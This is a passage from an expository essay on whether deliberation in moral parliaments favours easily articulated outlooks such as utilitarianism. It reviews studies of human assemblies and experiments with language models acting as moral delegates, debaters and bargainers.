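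Some groups can't agree about cases either. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids transfusions. Some members thought these women had the same right to refuse as any other adult. Some doctors felt they had a second patient, the fetus, and could not in good conscience let it die. After two years and several reversals, the committee gave up, described the competing principles and left the decision to patient and doctor. The National Commission may have found agreement easier because its members already had more in common.

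Agreement is also weak evidence that a group is right. Eleven Americans in the 1970s might have shared a blind spot that comparing cases would not reveal, because they would have misjudged the clear cases too.

### Articulate people and articulable views

Political theorists have raised a related worry about ordinary citizens. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation rewards people who can present their views as calm, reasonable arguments, and that these people tend to be privileged already. Sanders drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreman. Iris Marion Young argued in a 1996 essay that the usual norms of deliberation favour dispassionate, general speech that moves in order from premises to a conclusion. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as well.

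Sanders and Young were concerned with inequality between speakers, whereas the worry about delegates concerns inequality between views. These inequalities can favour opposite sides. A barrister may speak beautifully for loyalty, while a nervous teenager mumbles that the plan should save as many people as possible. If the barrister wins, the better speaker has prevailed even though the teenager's view is easier to articulate. Young's point about general speech applies to both inequalities, because a norm that favours arguing from general premises to a conclusion favours anyone whose view already has that form.

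The largest test of the claim about people comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts and fills in a confidential questionnaire before and after. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 of these polls to see whether groups moved towards the views that their more advantaged members had held at the start. They found no strong or regular movement towards those views, and only a faint tendency away from them. Fishkin invented the Deliberative Poll, so the team had some stake in the result, but the sample is large. The result is reassuring about moderated groups with a secret final vote, but it is weaker evidence about juries, which have neither a moderator nor a secret vote.

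Marlène Gerber, André Bächtiger and colleagues (2018) studied the quality of arguments at a 2009 poll that brought citizens from all over the European Union to Brussels. They scored what people said partly by how fully they justified it. Participants changed their opinions more often where discussions contained more reasoned justification, which supports step 2. Working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard, as Sanders would have predicted. Together, these findings don't establish that the middle class argued everyone else into its own opinions, because people can change their minds often without moving in one direction overall. The results from the 21 polls suggest that this is the usual pattern.

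In a Geneva experiment, by contrast, opinions changed most in the groups that argued worst. Lucio Baccaro, Bächtiger and Marion Deville (2016) had citizens discuss political rights for foreigners in groups with different rules. Participants in groups that didn't require them to take a position at the outset changed their opinions most, but they argued poorly, learned nothing measurable and were strongly influenced by the rest of their group. Participants in groups that required them to state a position first argued better, learned more and changed their opinions less.

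None of these studies sorted arguments by moral outlook, so they don't test whether views that are easier to put into words have an advantage. A scoring system that rewards complete justifications would probably rate "because it saves more lives" above "because he's her brother", but researchers would still have to check whether the first argument persuaded more listeners.

The closest thing to such a check is a citizens' assembly that could have adopted a tidy criterion. In 2004, 160 citizens of British Columbia spent most of a year choosing a voting system for the province. A single number, the gap between parties' shares of votes and seats, measures how proportional a system is, and a list system with one large constituency would have done best on it. The assembly instead settled on three values: proportional results, local representation and choice for voters. By 146 votes to 7, it recommended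 a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, which does fairly well on all three. Advocates of pure proportionality had the simplest case but didn't prevail. However, a voting system is a less emotional subject than a dilemma about killing, and many members may have valued a local representative before anyone argued for one.

The record is harder to interpret when the question is closer to moral theory. In 2017 the Irish Citizens' Assembly considered abortion. Its 99 members heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, as well as recorded accounts from women who had faced a crisis pregnancy. Of those voting, 64% supported legal abortion for any reason within a time limit. Someone who thinks explicit principles win could credit the principle that a woman may decide what happens to her body, while a follower of Young could credit the recordings. Campaigners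 against abortion complained that the assembly's choice of speakers was biased. Whether the members learned something or were talked out of a correct view depends on the moral status of the fetus, which was part of what they had met to discuss.

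## Experiments with language models as delegates

Researchers can have the same language model speak for loyalty in one debate and for total well-being in the next, and repeat each debate as often as they like. This should help separate the merits of an outlook from the skill of its advocate, which nobody can do by rerunning the National Commission with better or worse advocates. So far, though, the experiments are few and mostly small, and almost all the models in them came out in 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than those now in use.

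### Arguing from a given theory

A parliament of AI delegates would be lopsided if models argued well for some outlooks and badly for others. The best evidence comes from *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning. Its questions range from whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked out of kindness to whether an AI system should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. In 150 of the scenarios, the model has to reason within one of five moral theories, with thirty for each.

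Three of the theories are Kantian deontology, Aristotelian virtue ethics and Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure minus pain. The other two base morality on agreement. In Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, the moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to because each of them gains.

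Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty criteria for a good answer to each scenario and weighted them by importance. Another language model then checked which criteria each answer met. Its judgments matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' judgments matched one another. The score is roughly the weighted share of criteria that the answer gets right. For example, an answer that meets a criterion worth 3 points, misses one worth 2 and avoids a mistake worth 2 gets 5 points out of 7, or 71%.

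The researchers tested fourteen models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They scored both the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and the answer itself. These are the average scores:

| Theory | Reasoning beforehand | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Bentham's utilitarianism | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6% | 73.1% |
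| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0% | 73.5% |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7% | 68.8% |

The researchers conclude from the reasoning scores that models are biased towards utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. They suggest this may be because academic writing discusses these theories more, or because training on human preferences indirectly favours them.

The gap matters less if other delegates hear only the final answer. In final answers, virtue ethics trails utilitarianism by 2.5 percentage points instead of 6.8, and two of the fourteen models did better on virtue ethics. Some of the larger gap may arise because companies often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% on virtue ethics for its summarised reasoning but 74.6% for its answers, so the summaries evidently left out some of its reasoning about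 virtue ethics.

Contractarianism came last on both measures, which counts against the idea that models argue best for systematic theories. Gauthier's theory is highly systematic, deriving morality from rational self-interest. But people have written far less about it than about Kant or Bentham, so the result fits the explanation from academic writing better. The five theories include neither a pluralist view like Ross's nor common-sense morality. The nearest substitute is virtue ethics, which relies heavily on judgment.

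The scores also don't measure persuasion. An answer can mention everything an expert would want without persuading its readers. A story about one hungry brother might convince them and still score badly.

### Training a model to hold an outlook

Developers could also train a delegate instead of giving it instructions. An and Du (2026) tried this in *MoralReason*, using 680 scenarios in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. In one, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the choice is whether to kill him. An and Du had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reason through every scenario as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and treated its verdicts as the correct answers for each outlook. It chose to kill the soldier when reasoning as a utilitarian and to spare him when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue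 ethicist.

An and Du then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from April 2025, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn rewards. A copy trained on utilitarianism gained 3 points for choosing the utilitarian action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It could also gain up to 2 points for using words associated with utilitarianism. An and Du used 119 scenarios for training and 50 others for testing, and the three outlooks disagreed on all of them.

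The table below gives each copy's best result on the test scenarios. The three scores measure how closely the copy's choices matched each outlook, and they add up to about 1.

| Copy of the model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
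| Trained on virtue ethics | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

An and Du attribute the failure with virtue ethics to the model already leaning that way. This can't fully explain it, because 0.586 is well below the utilitarian copy's 0.964. Utilitarian verdicts may also follow a simpler pattern. A hundred or so examples may be enough for a model to learn to judge by who gains and who loses, but too few for it to learn what a good person would notice in each new situation. McDowell's view of moral knowledge would predict this. If he was right, systematic theories would have an advantage before any debate began, because developers could produce reliable delegates for them with fewer examples.

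However, the experiment used one small model, with one training run for each outlook. An and Du also reported the best score on the test scenarios at any point during training, which inflates the results. The deontological copy, for example, peaked halfway through and then got worse. Claude wrote the answer key, so the virtue ethics verdicts might have been hard to learn because Claude was inconsistent, not because virtue ethics is subtle.

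The model originally leaned towards virtue ethics, whereas the models in *MOREBENCH* reasoned worse from virtue ethics than from utilitarianism. These were different models and different tests, but a model can be inclined to act on one outlook and better at arguing for another. *MOREBENCH* also compared its fourteen models' scores with how highly each model ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and care, and found no significant correlation. With only fourteen models, it could have missed a modest one.

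### The outlook, the training text or the scoring

These two studies don't establish why virtue ethics did worse. The outlook may be hard to put into words, models may have read too few good examples of people reasoning from it, or the tests may score it unfairly.

*MOREBENCH* can't separate these explanations, because each theory had its own scenarios and criteria. Perhaps the thirty virtue ethics scenarios were harder, or the experts who wrote the criteria for them were more demanding. One could check this by having the same experts write criteria for the same scenarios under all five theories. To test the role of training text, one could give the models several worked examples of each theory before they answer. If they then did as well on virtue ethics as on the other theories, the problem was probably a shortage of examples.

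If a delegate represents an outlook poorly because it was trained on too few examples, the fault is in the delegate, and more examples would fix it. If the outlook itself is hard to state explicitly, better training will help only up to a point. These two causes are hard to separate completely, because the nature of an outlook affects how much people write about it.

### When copies of one model discuss a dilemma

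Even if a model could represent every outlook equally well, discussion might favour some of them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested six models released between September 2024 and April 2025: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Each judged dilemmas alone and then in pairs and groups of three, usually with copies of itself. After six rounds of discussion, each agent privately rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7.

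The dilemmas were either personal or impersonal. In one example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect other people with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop him. In the personal version, she considers poisoning him, and in the impersonal version, she considers pressing a hospital override that would end his life automatically. After discussion, all six models rated harm in the personal dilemmas as more acceptable, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups larger than two. Their ratings for the impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

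In their conference poster, the researchers report an estimated shift of 0.64 for the personal dilemmas and −0.02 for the impersonal ones. If these are log odds, as is usual for such statistical models, discussion nearly doubled the odds that an agent would rate a personal harm above any given point on the scale.

This looks like the human utilitarian shift, except that the models kept their new views in their private ratings, while people in the first Munich experiment returned to their earlier views when they were alone again. But the models' ratings weren't private in the same sense, because the discussion presumably remained in the text they were working from. It was as if the people in Munich had filled in their last questionnaire with a transcript of the meeting in front of them.

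The mechanism also seems to differ from the one in humans and to vary between models. The researchers measured features of the arguments, such as how emotional or abstract they were, but these didn't explain why the ratings rose. So it's unclear whether good utilitarian arguments caused the rise, as step 2 requires.

These agents weren't delegates either, since nobody had asked them to represent anything. They had also learned from the same text, so persuasive arguments theory would predict little change in their views. They may still have raised different points, because a model's output is partly random. But the shift could equally have come from each copy reading a mild endorsement of harm and writing a slightly stronger one.

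Results from pairs of different models slightly support this suspicion. On the same scale, these pairs became less utilitarian (−0.30), while pairs of identical models became more utilitarian (0.29). But pairs of models that differed in size became much more utilitarian (1.40), which doesn't fit the simple explanation that copies agree with themselves.

### A utilitarian agent meets a deontological one

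A follow-up experiment by the same researchers is much more relevant to the worry about delegates, because they instructed some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. When two deontological agents talked, their ratings became more utilitarian by 0.38, but when a deontological agent talked to a utilitarian one, the pair's ratings became less utilitarian by 0.32.

This is the opposite of what the utilitarian version of the worry predicts. If utilitarian arguments were unusually persuasive, the mixed pairs should have become more utilitarian, and the pairs without a utilitarian should have had little reason to. Suppose the utilitarian agent in a mixed pair starts at 6 and the deontological one at 2, for an average of 4. If the average falls to 3.7, the utilitarian must have conceded more than its partner, for example by dropping to 4.8 while the deontologist rose to only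 2.6.

The two deontologists' ratings may have risen because agents that start near the bottom of the scale have more room to move up than down. Even aimless discussion could then raise their ratings. That wouldn't explain the result for the mixed pairs, which should start nearer the middle. The companies that make these models train them not to encourage violence, so perhaps a model playing a utilitarian abandons the role more easily when someone objects to killing. In that case, the training would partly explain why the deontological agent wins.

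A study of models answering alone, Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), gives this idea some support. It follows up an earlier finding that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same year. When the prompt asked "Should I...?", GPT-4o often refused to give advice, which made it look less utilitarian than it was. When the prompt asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models tested gave mostly utilitarian answers. On the footbridge case, reasoning models still tended to be more utilitarian than the others, though they often refused to answer or gave a different verdict.

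Himmelreich concludes that nobody should trust a result from a single wording, and the same caution applies to the experiments on groups. A delegate that declines to recommend a killing may be following its assigned theory or a safety rule, and the other delegates will hear much the same thing either way. Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the group experiment with a model released in 2026.

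### Six delegates and 32 ventilators

The closest experiment to a parliament of assigned delegates is a pair of debates in *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), run on OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. Six delegates, all o3 with different instructions, had to recommend a rule for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients in an English health system. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot.

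The delegates could choose among four rules. The first gave ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, and allowed doctors to take one away after 48 hours if the patient was doing badly and someone else had a better chance. The second also ranked patients by their chances, but never took a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. If patients tied for the last ventilator, it was assigned by a lottery weighted towards NHS staff and people from deprived areas. The third was a simpler version in which patients kept their ventilators for as long as treatment could help. The fourth gave extra points to essential workers, and no delegate voted for it.

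For the second debate, Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist, who stresses relationships and vulnerability, with a deontologist and a legal arbiter. The other four delegates took part in both debates.

| Delegate | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive care nurse | Reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | First allocation stands |
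| Disability rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | not present |
| Legal arbiter | not present | Lottery for ties |
| Deontologist | not present | First allocation stands |

In the first debate, the consequentialist delegate, which aimed for the greatest total welfare, calculated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. When told that taking patients off ventilators would traumatise staff, it replied that the benefits outweighed this harm by about six to one. It still lost by four votes to two. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, that whichever delegate has the figures wins.

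In the second debate, the legal arbiter said that no English authority supported withdrawing a ventilator just to give it to someone else. The deontologist said that doing so would use one patient as a means to save another. This time the consequentialist included the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving, and concluded that the lottery was better. It estimated that the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, but bring a gain worth about 75 years of healthy life.

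The consequentialist had changed its vote because it revised its view of the facts while keeping its values, like Kira's delegate who learns that the curry contains shrimp paste. It had also used Sidgwick's technique of accepting an objection by counting it as a disadvantage, but here the technique led it to give up its own proposal. A utilitarian calculation can include any harm that someone can describe, so opponents who can't refute the theory can still change its verdict by pointing one out.

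But there is reason to doubt the figures. If both estimates refer to the 58 patients in the scenario, a loss of less than 2% is about one person. In the first debate, the same delegate had expected reallocation to save at least six. Zohny held the facts of the case constant, so the model seems to have produced new numbers that fit the new discussion. A human expert might have asked where they came from. Even crude figures are hard to argue against, and this is a bigger problem when a delegate can produce a plausible one for either side in seconds.

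The most serious limitation is that Zohny ran each debate only once. Suppose that the consequentialist would vote for reallocation in 60% of debates, regardless of who else was on the panel. The chance of it doing so in the first debate but not the second would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, so the switch could easily have been luck. Three of the four returning delegates changed their votes. The newcomers may have influenced them, or these delegates' votes may vary a good deal from one run to the next. Running each debate twenty times would help distinguish these explanations.

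If the influence was real, it supports the broader claim about codified views better than the claim about utilitarianism. The newcomers represented the law and a Kantian principle, and two delegates stopped supporting reallocation after they joined. But the same rule won with or without them. Every rule on the list also ranked patients by their chances of survival, so the options already reflected much of the consequentialist's position.

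### Giving an outlook its instructions

The delegates in Zohny's debates had little trouble finding things to say, including those without a master rule. The nurse admitted that moving ventilators would undermine trust, but argued that so would telling a family that there was no ventilator and letting the patient die in the emergency department while another patient with almost no chance occupied a machine. She proposed a longer trial of treatment as a compromise. A good pluralist argues this way, describing the case so that both considerations are hard to ignore. The same model played both the nurse and the consequentialist, so both roles drew on the same training data.

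This fluency weakens step 1 for AI delegates. People often can't name the principle behind their own judgments, but a language model rarely fails to produce reasons. The danger is that it will supply reasons its constituents don't have. If someone objects to a plan without knowing why, their delegate may explain the objection persuasively but wrongly, then drop the objection when the explanation fails.

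Setting up a delegate can also make its outlook more systematic. Zohny wrote a file for each delegate stating its core principle, the questions it would ask, its criteria for deciding and the moves it must avoid. This is easy for a consequentialist, but whoever writes the file for common sense would have to choose a core principle, and starting from one would remove part of what made the view pluralist. Zohny doesn't discuss this problem, and the experiment had no common-sense delegate that could have raised it. An alternative would be to give the delegate a few hundred judgments made by the people it represents and let it argue by comparison, as the National Commission did.

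### Stubborn models and speaking order

The agents in Zohny's debates all ran on one model, but a real parliament might use several. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found that models differ greatly in how readily they revise their judgments. The study used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault, chosen because they had divided readers most. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which represented an outlook.

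In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and tried again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the share of all 1,000 cases in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Debate | First model changed | Second model changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |

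In 290 of the 1,000 cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and later reached agreement. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six cases overall, so at least 284 of those agreements came about because Gemini changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient, initially clearing the poster in about 85% of cases, compared with roughly half for Gemini. Their joint verdicts therefore leaned towards GPT-4.1's, and an observer might have concluded that the arguments for leniency were better.

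The gap between 41.2% and 0.6% is far wider than the one that reshaped the parliament in the toy model of persuasion, and it comes from the models themselves, since neither model was defending an assigned view. If a utilitarian delegate running on GPT-4.1 had debated a pluralist delegate running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the utilitarian might have won nearly every argument. That would have looked like an argumentative advantage for utilitarianism, but swapping the models would probably have reversed the result.

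In the other format, the models spoke in turn, so later speakers read the earlier verdicts before giving their own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini then became highly conforming, and the order of speaking strongly affected what they said. Claude conformed less. GPT-4.1 thus often followed others when they spoke first, although it hardly ever changed its view after stating it. The Geneva experiment suggests that people, too, change their minds less once they have stated a position.

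A delegate could therefore gain influence just by speaking early. This could favour systematic theories if they reach verdicts faster than other outlooks. Suppose a chair asks whoever is ready to begin. The utilitarian has already calculated an answer while the common-sense delegate is still thinking, so the utilitarian goes first and the others adjust to what it said. This is an extrapolation, since the delegates in these debates had no moral theories and the researchers fixed the speaking order.

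Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model list up to five values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication, in each explanation the debating models gave. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates where they never agreed. The models may have agreed because they had come to share reasons. Alternatively, a model may have changed its verdict for some other reason and then explained it with what the other model had just said, since that was the easiest source of reasons.

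An experiment in *MOREBENCH* suggests that reasons do affect a model's verdict when it treats them as its own. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning on thirty dilemmas with an argument by a human expert. When the argument supported the opposite action, the three models tested changed their choice in 81–92% of cases. When it supported the action the model had already chosen, they changed in 10% or fewer. GPT-4.1, which wasn't among these three, almost never changed its position in response to another model's argument. So an argument's influence may depend less on its quality than on whether the listener takes it for its own thinking, as with the women who talked themselves into choosing a poster of a cat on a rope.

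### Testing for unequal advocacy

Using the same model for every delegate removes the differences between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but it doesn't make the delegates equally good advocates. If a model can produce more arguments for utilitarianism than for loyalty, every copy has the same gap. The final answers in *MOREBENCH* don't clearly show that such gaps shrink as models become more capable. Among the GPT-5 models, the largest did 4.5 percentage points better on utilitarianism than on virtue ethics, while the smallest did 2.5 points worse. Among the Gemini 2.5 models, the largest had the smallest gap.

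A better test could also build on those thirty dilemmas. Experts had written a strong argument for each of the two possible actions, and the two sets scored almost the same against the criteria. An experimenter could commission similar pairs for a utilitarian and a pluralist outlook, show each reader only one of the two, and count how many change their minds. Arguments that cover the relevant points equally well may still differ in skill, but they would be more closely matched than in any experiment so far.

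The next step would be to vary the advocate's skill. Suppose that a strong model wins over 12 readers in 100 when it argues for utilitarianism and 10 when it argues for pluralism, while a weak model wins over 8 for utilitarianism and 2 for pluralism. The pluralist outlook would lose far more from having a weak advocate, and its constituents would have good reason to object to a parliament that used weak models. If the weak model instead won over 10 for utilitarianism and 8 for pluralism, both outlooks would lose equally. Utilitarianism's remaining lead of two readers might be due to its merits or to something that makes it easier to argue for at any level of skill. Nobody has yet published such an experiment.

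## Proposed remedies and their costs

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several procedures that would limit argumentative advantage, though nearly always for other reasons. Each procedure weakens one step in the argument but gives up something people want from deliberation.

### Delegates who can only bargain

If representatives can't change their minds, a good argument can't win them over. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop such a scheme, the Moral Marketplace Theory. A person who is unsure which moral view is right imagines a representative for each view and gives it a share of her money in proportion to her credence. Each representative can spend its share as it likes, and two representatives make a deal only if both prefer it to spending their shares separately. They mainly wanted to explain why a donor torn between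 two charities might reasonably split her money. But the scheme would also block step 2, because a representative's influence comes from its share of the money.

In one of their examples, Jane is evenly torn between a utilitarian view on which creating happy people is good and an anti-natalist view on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. Without a deal, one representative would spend half her savings on fertility treatment, the other would spend half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both think that malaria nets do some good. If Jane spends fractions f, c and m of her savings on fertility, contraception and nets, the results are worth

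utilitarian view: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalist view: −10f + 10c + 3m

With no deal, f and c are both 0.5 and each view gets 0. Nash's bargaining solution is to spend everything on nets, because the product of the two gains is then 3 × 3 = 9, which is higher than for any other split. The representatives can reach this deal without discussing population ethics.

In another example, George is confident in a common-sense morality that permits him to spend his savings on a car, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must give them to the needy. Kaczmarek and colleagues picture the Singer representative jumping up and down and pleading while the common-sense representative folds his arms. The common-sense representative owns a share of the savings and has nothing to gain from a deal. He doesn't have to explain why the car is permissible, so George may spend that share on it. On the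 desert island, the common-sense representative would likewise own some of the food and could feed the hungry brother from it without explaining why brotherhood matters.

Many decisions can't be divided like this. Suppose someone has 10% credence that he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that he shouldn't. The representatives have no deal to make. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". They also consider doing whatever the lottery would most probably choose, which in a case like this leaves the smaller view with no influence.

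For simplicity, the theory also covers only views in which numbers can express how much better one option is than another, so common-sense morality again risks being excluded. If someone invents the numbers for it, people who are good at quantifying will gain some of the influence that people who are good at arguing had before.

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool, a website for exploring how to divide a charitable budget, has the same limitation. Users choose how much weight to give various worldviews. The tool scores hypothetical projects according to each worldview, then applies a procedure the user selects, such as voting or bargaining. There is no debate between worldviews, so eloquence makes no difference at that stage, but the tool doesn't otherwise correct for unequal arguments. A user who has just read a brilliant utilitarian will presumably be influenced by that when she sets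 the weights.

The biggest drawback of pure bargaining is that delegates can't act on what they learn about morality. If a delegate for human welfare hears a sound argument that the pain of pigs matters too, she has to go on voting as if it didn't. Kira could change her credences before the next decision, but then arguments would affect the seats after all. The loss is small for someone who is still undecided after hearing all the relevant considerations, but it may be large for someone who has barely thought about animals and so has more left to learn.

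In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to bargain while holding fixed values. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, took opposing roles from a list of 25 pairs. One pair set data-driven reasoning against emotion-centred judgment, a contrast close to that between the utilitarian and the common-sense delegate. The copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan for a dilemma. Another model scored the plan from 0 to 5 for how well it expanded people's capacity to act, and a failure to agree scored 0. During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9.

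Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and one of their examples seems to show this. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One role wants to protect confidentiality, while the other wants justice. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily. This satisfies both sides if the client agrees, but the hard question is what to do if he refuses.

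The experiment doesn't address unequal arguments, since Anantaprayoon and colleagues don't report whether one role in a pair got its way more often. The scoring might even make the problem worse, because a model that scores nothing without an agreement learns not to hold out, and holding out may be the only way a delegate can defend an objection she can't explain.

### Arguing about facts but not values

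A milder rule would let delegates argue about facts and suggest new options, but bar them from trying to change one another's moral views or the allocation of seats. Kira's delegates could still find out about the shrimp paste and propose the mushroom pie. Step 2 would then hold only for arguments that help delegates apply the values they already have.

This rule is hard to enforce because many claims mix facts with values. When doctors on the hospital ethics committee said that a pregnant woman's fetus was a second patient, they were both describing their work and taking a moral position. A chair could not keep out the moral argument without also keeping out something the committee needed to discuss.

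A ban on conversion would also protect some delegates better than others. If a utilitarian starts giving promises weight of their own, he has clearly left his view. A pluralist, such as the common-sense delegate, has no formula, so her verdicts can change a great deal while she remains a pluralist. For example, the castaway whose weight on survival rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when someone asked for her reasons never changed her allegiance. The ban would therefore protect the utilitarian from the common-sense delegate's arguments, but it wouldn't stop his arguments from changing her verdicts.

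One could freeze the pluralist's weights as well, but *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) gives a good reason not to. It proposes an AI system that weighs reasons from many moral traditions, and criticises systems that apply weights learned in advance. Deliberation often changes people's understanding of what is at stake, and then the old weights no longer fit. Suppose a care robot has to treat a confused patient who is resisting, and it learns that other carers once held him down by force. This new fact should probably give his dignity more weight than it would have in a typical case.

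A better safeguard might be to test delegates on old cases. Before a debate, the common-sense delegate judges 200 cases that her constituents have already judged, and agrees with them on 180. If she judges the same cases after the debate and agrees on only 150, the debate has probably changed her values, because the facts of those cases are the same. If she still agrees on 180, a new verdict on the case under debate more likely reflects something particular to that case. An AI delegate could take the test in minutes. The test would also flag a delegate who had changed her mind for good reasons, so someone would have to look at which cases she now judged differently.

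The Automated Moral Parliament that Ouwerx and colleagues designed, in which delegates edit one another's answers, comes close to this kind of deliberation. Each delegate has a generator that drafts an answer, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' drafts, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 by the delegate's moral theory. Each draft passes through all the other delegates' modifiers, and the finished draft with the highest total score, weighted by credence, wins. To discourage edits that merely appeal to every delegate, the training gives a modifier a bonus for a winning draft only if its own delegate's evaluator also rates the draft highly enough.

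Persuasion would have little effect here, because the evaluators' standards stay the same while the drafts change. Evaluators also learn from scored examples, so in theory a common-sense evaluator would not need a stated principle. But Ouwerx and colleagues leave common-sense ethics to future work and don't discuss unequal arguments. A modifier that writes better than the others might also gain influence, restoring the advantage in another form.

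They tested only the evaluators, giving Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 scored examples and then 20 new answers to score. Measured against human scores, models that gave a separate score for each theory had 57% less error on average than models that gave one score for all three. The comparison favoured the parliament, because a single number can't match three different human scores. For example, an answer in favour of sacrificing one life to save many had human scores of 0.1 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a whole parliament would work.

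### Helping the views that argue badly

A parliament could try to make the contest fairer instead of limiting argument. This remedy targets step 1. The organisers might give the common-sense delegate the strongest available AI model, or have her study Ross and Williams before she speaks. Extending the debate is riskier. It could give her time to find a reply, as Ross eventually did to Sidgwick, but in the toy model of persuasion it also gives the more persuasive side more chances to convert people. Giving her more time to prepare before the debate would avoid that problem.

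Equally skilled advocates can fare very differently if the judge's standards suit one of them. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debate whether free will exists, one as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural. Each had the same opportunities to challenge the other, and a third copy judged each exchange. When the judge applied logic alone, or logic and ethics together, the empiricist dominated. When it applied deontological ethics alone, the believer in the supernatural came out ahead with similar arguments. Neither side represented a moral outlook, and Giovannelli and Kent ran only ten debates with each set of standards. Still, a parliament that equalises its advocates should also check who or what judges their arguments.

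The scoring in this system also rewards having a lot to say. Each agent tries to raise the strength of its main thesis, which by default is

average strength of its claims × n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of claims. An agent with one conviction of strength 0.9 gets 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. An agent with five claims of strength 0.6 gets 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so five middling reasons beat one strong conviction. The system also caps the strength of any claim that has no stated support. Giovannelli and Kent want agents to develop broad, well-supported positions, which is sensible for many questions. For the common-sense delegate, though, these rules would build the argumentative advantage into the arithmetic.

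Another way to help her is to accept testimony and comparisons between cases in place of principles, much as the National Commission did. The hungry brother could then speak for himself, but this favors whoever has the most vivid story. On the island, the utilitarian expects equal shares to lead to three more deaths, and nobody knows in advance who would die. Those three people can't testify, so the utilitarian could fairly object that a procedure built on stories overlooks them.

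Equal advocacy is also as hard to recognise here as in an experiment. If the organisers strengthen the common-sense delegate's advocacy until she persuades as many listeners as the utilitarian does, they have assumed that neither has the better case.

### Counting intuitions that nobody can explain

A parliament could instead count a delegate's sense that something is wrong as evidence, even if she can't support it. A view would then have some influence without explicit argument, contrary to step 2. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, the company asks Claude to "take moral intuitions seriously as data points even when they resist systematic justification". It wants Claude to keep an appropriate degree of uncertainty about which moral views are right rather than adopt a fixed ethical framework.

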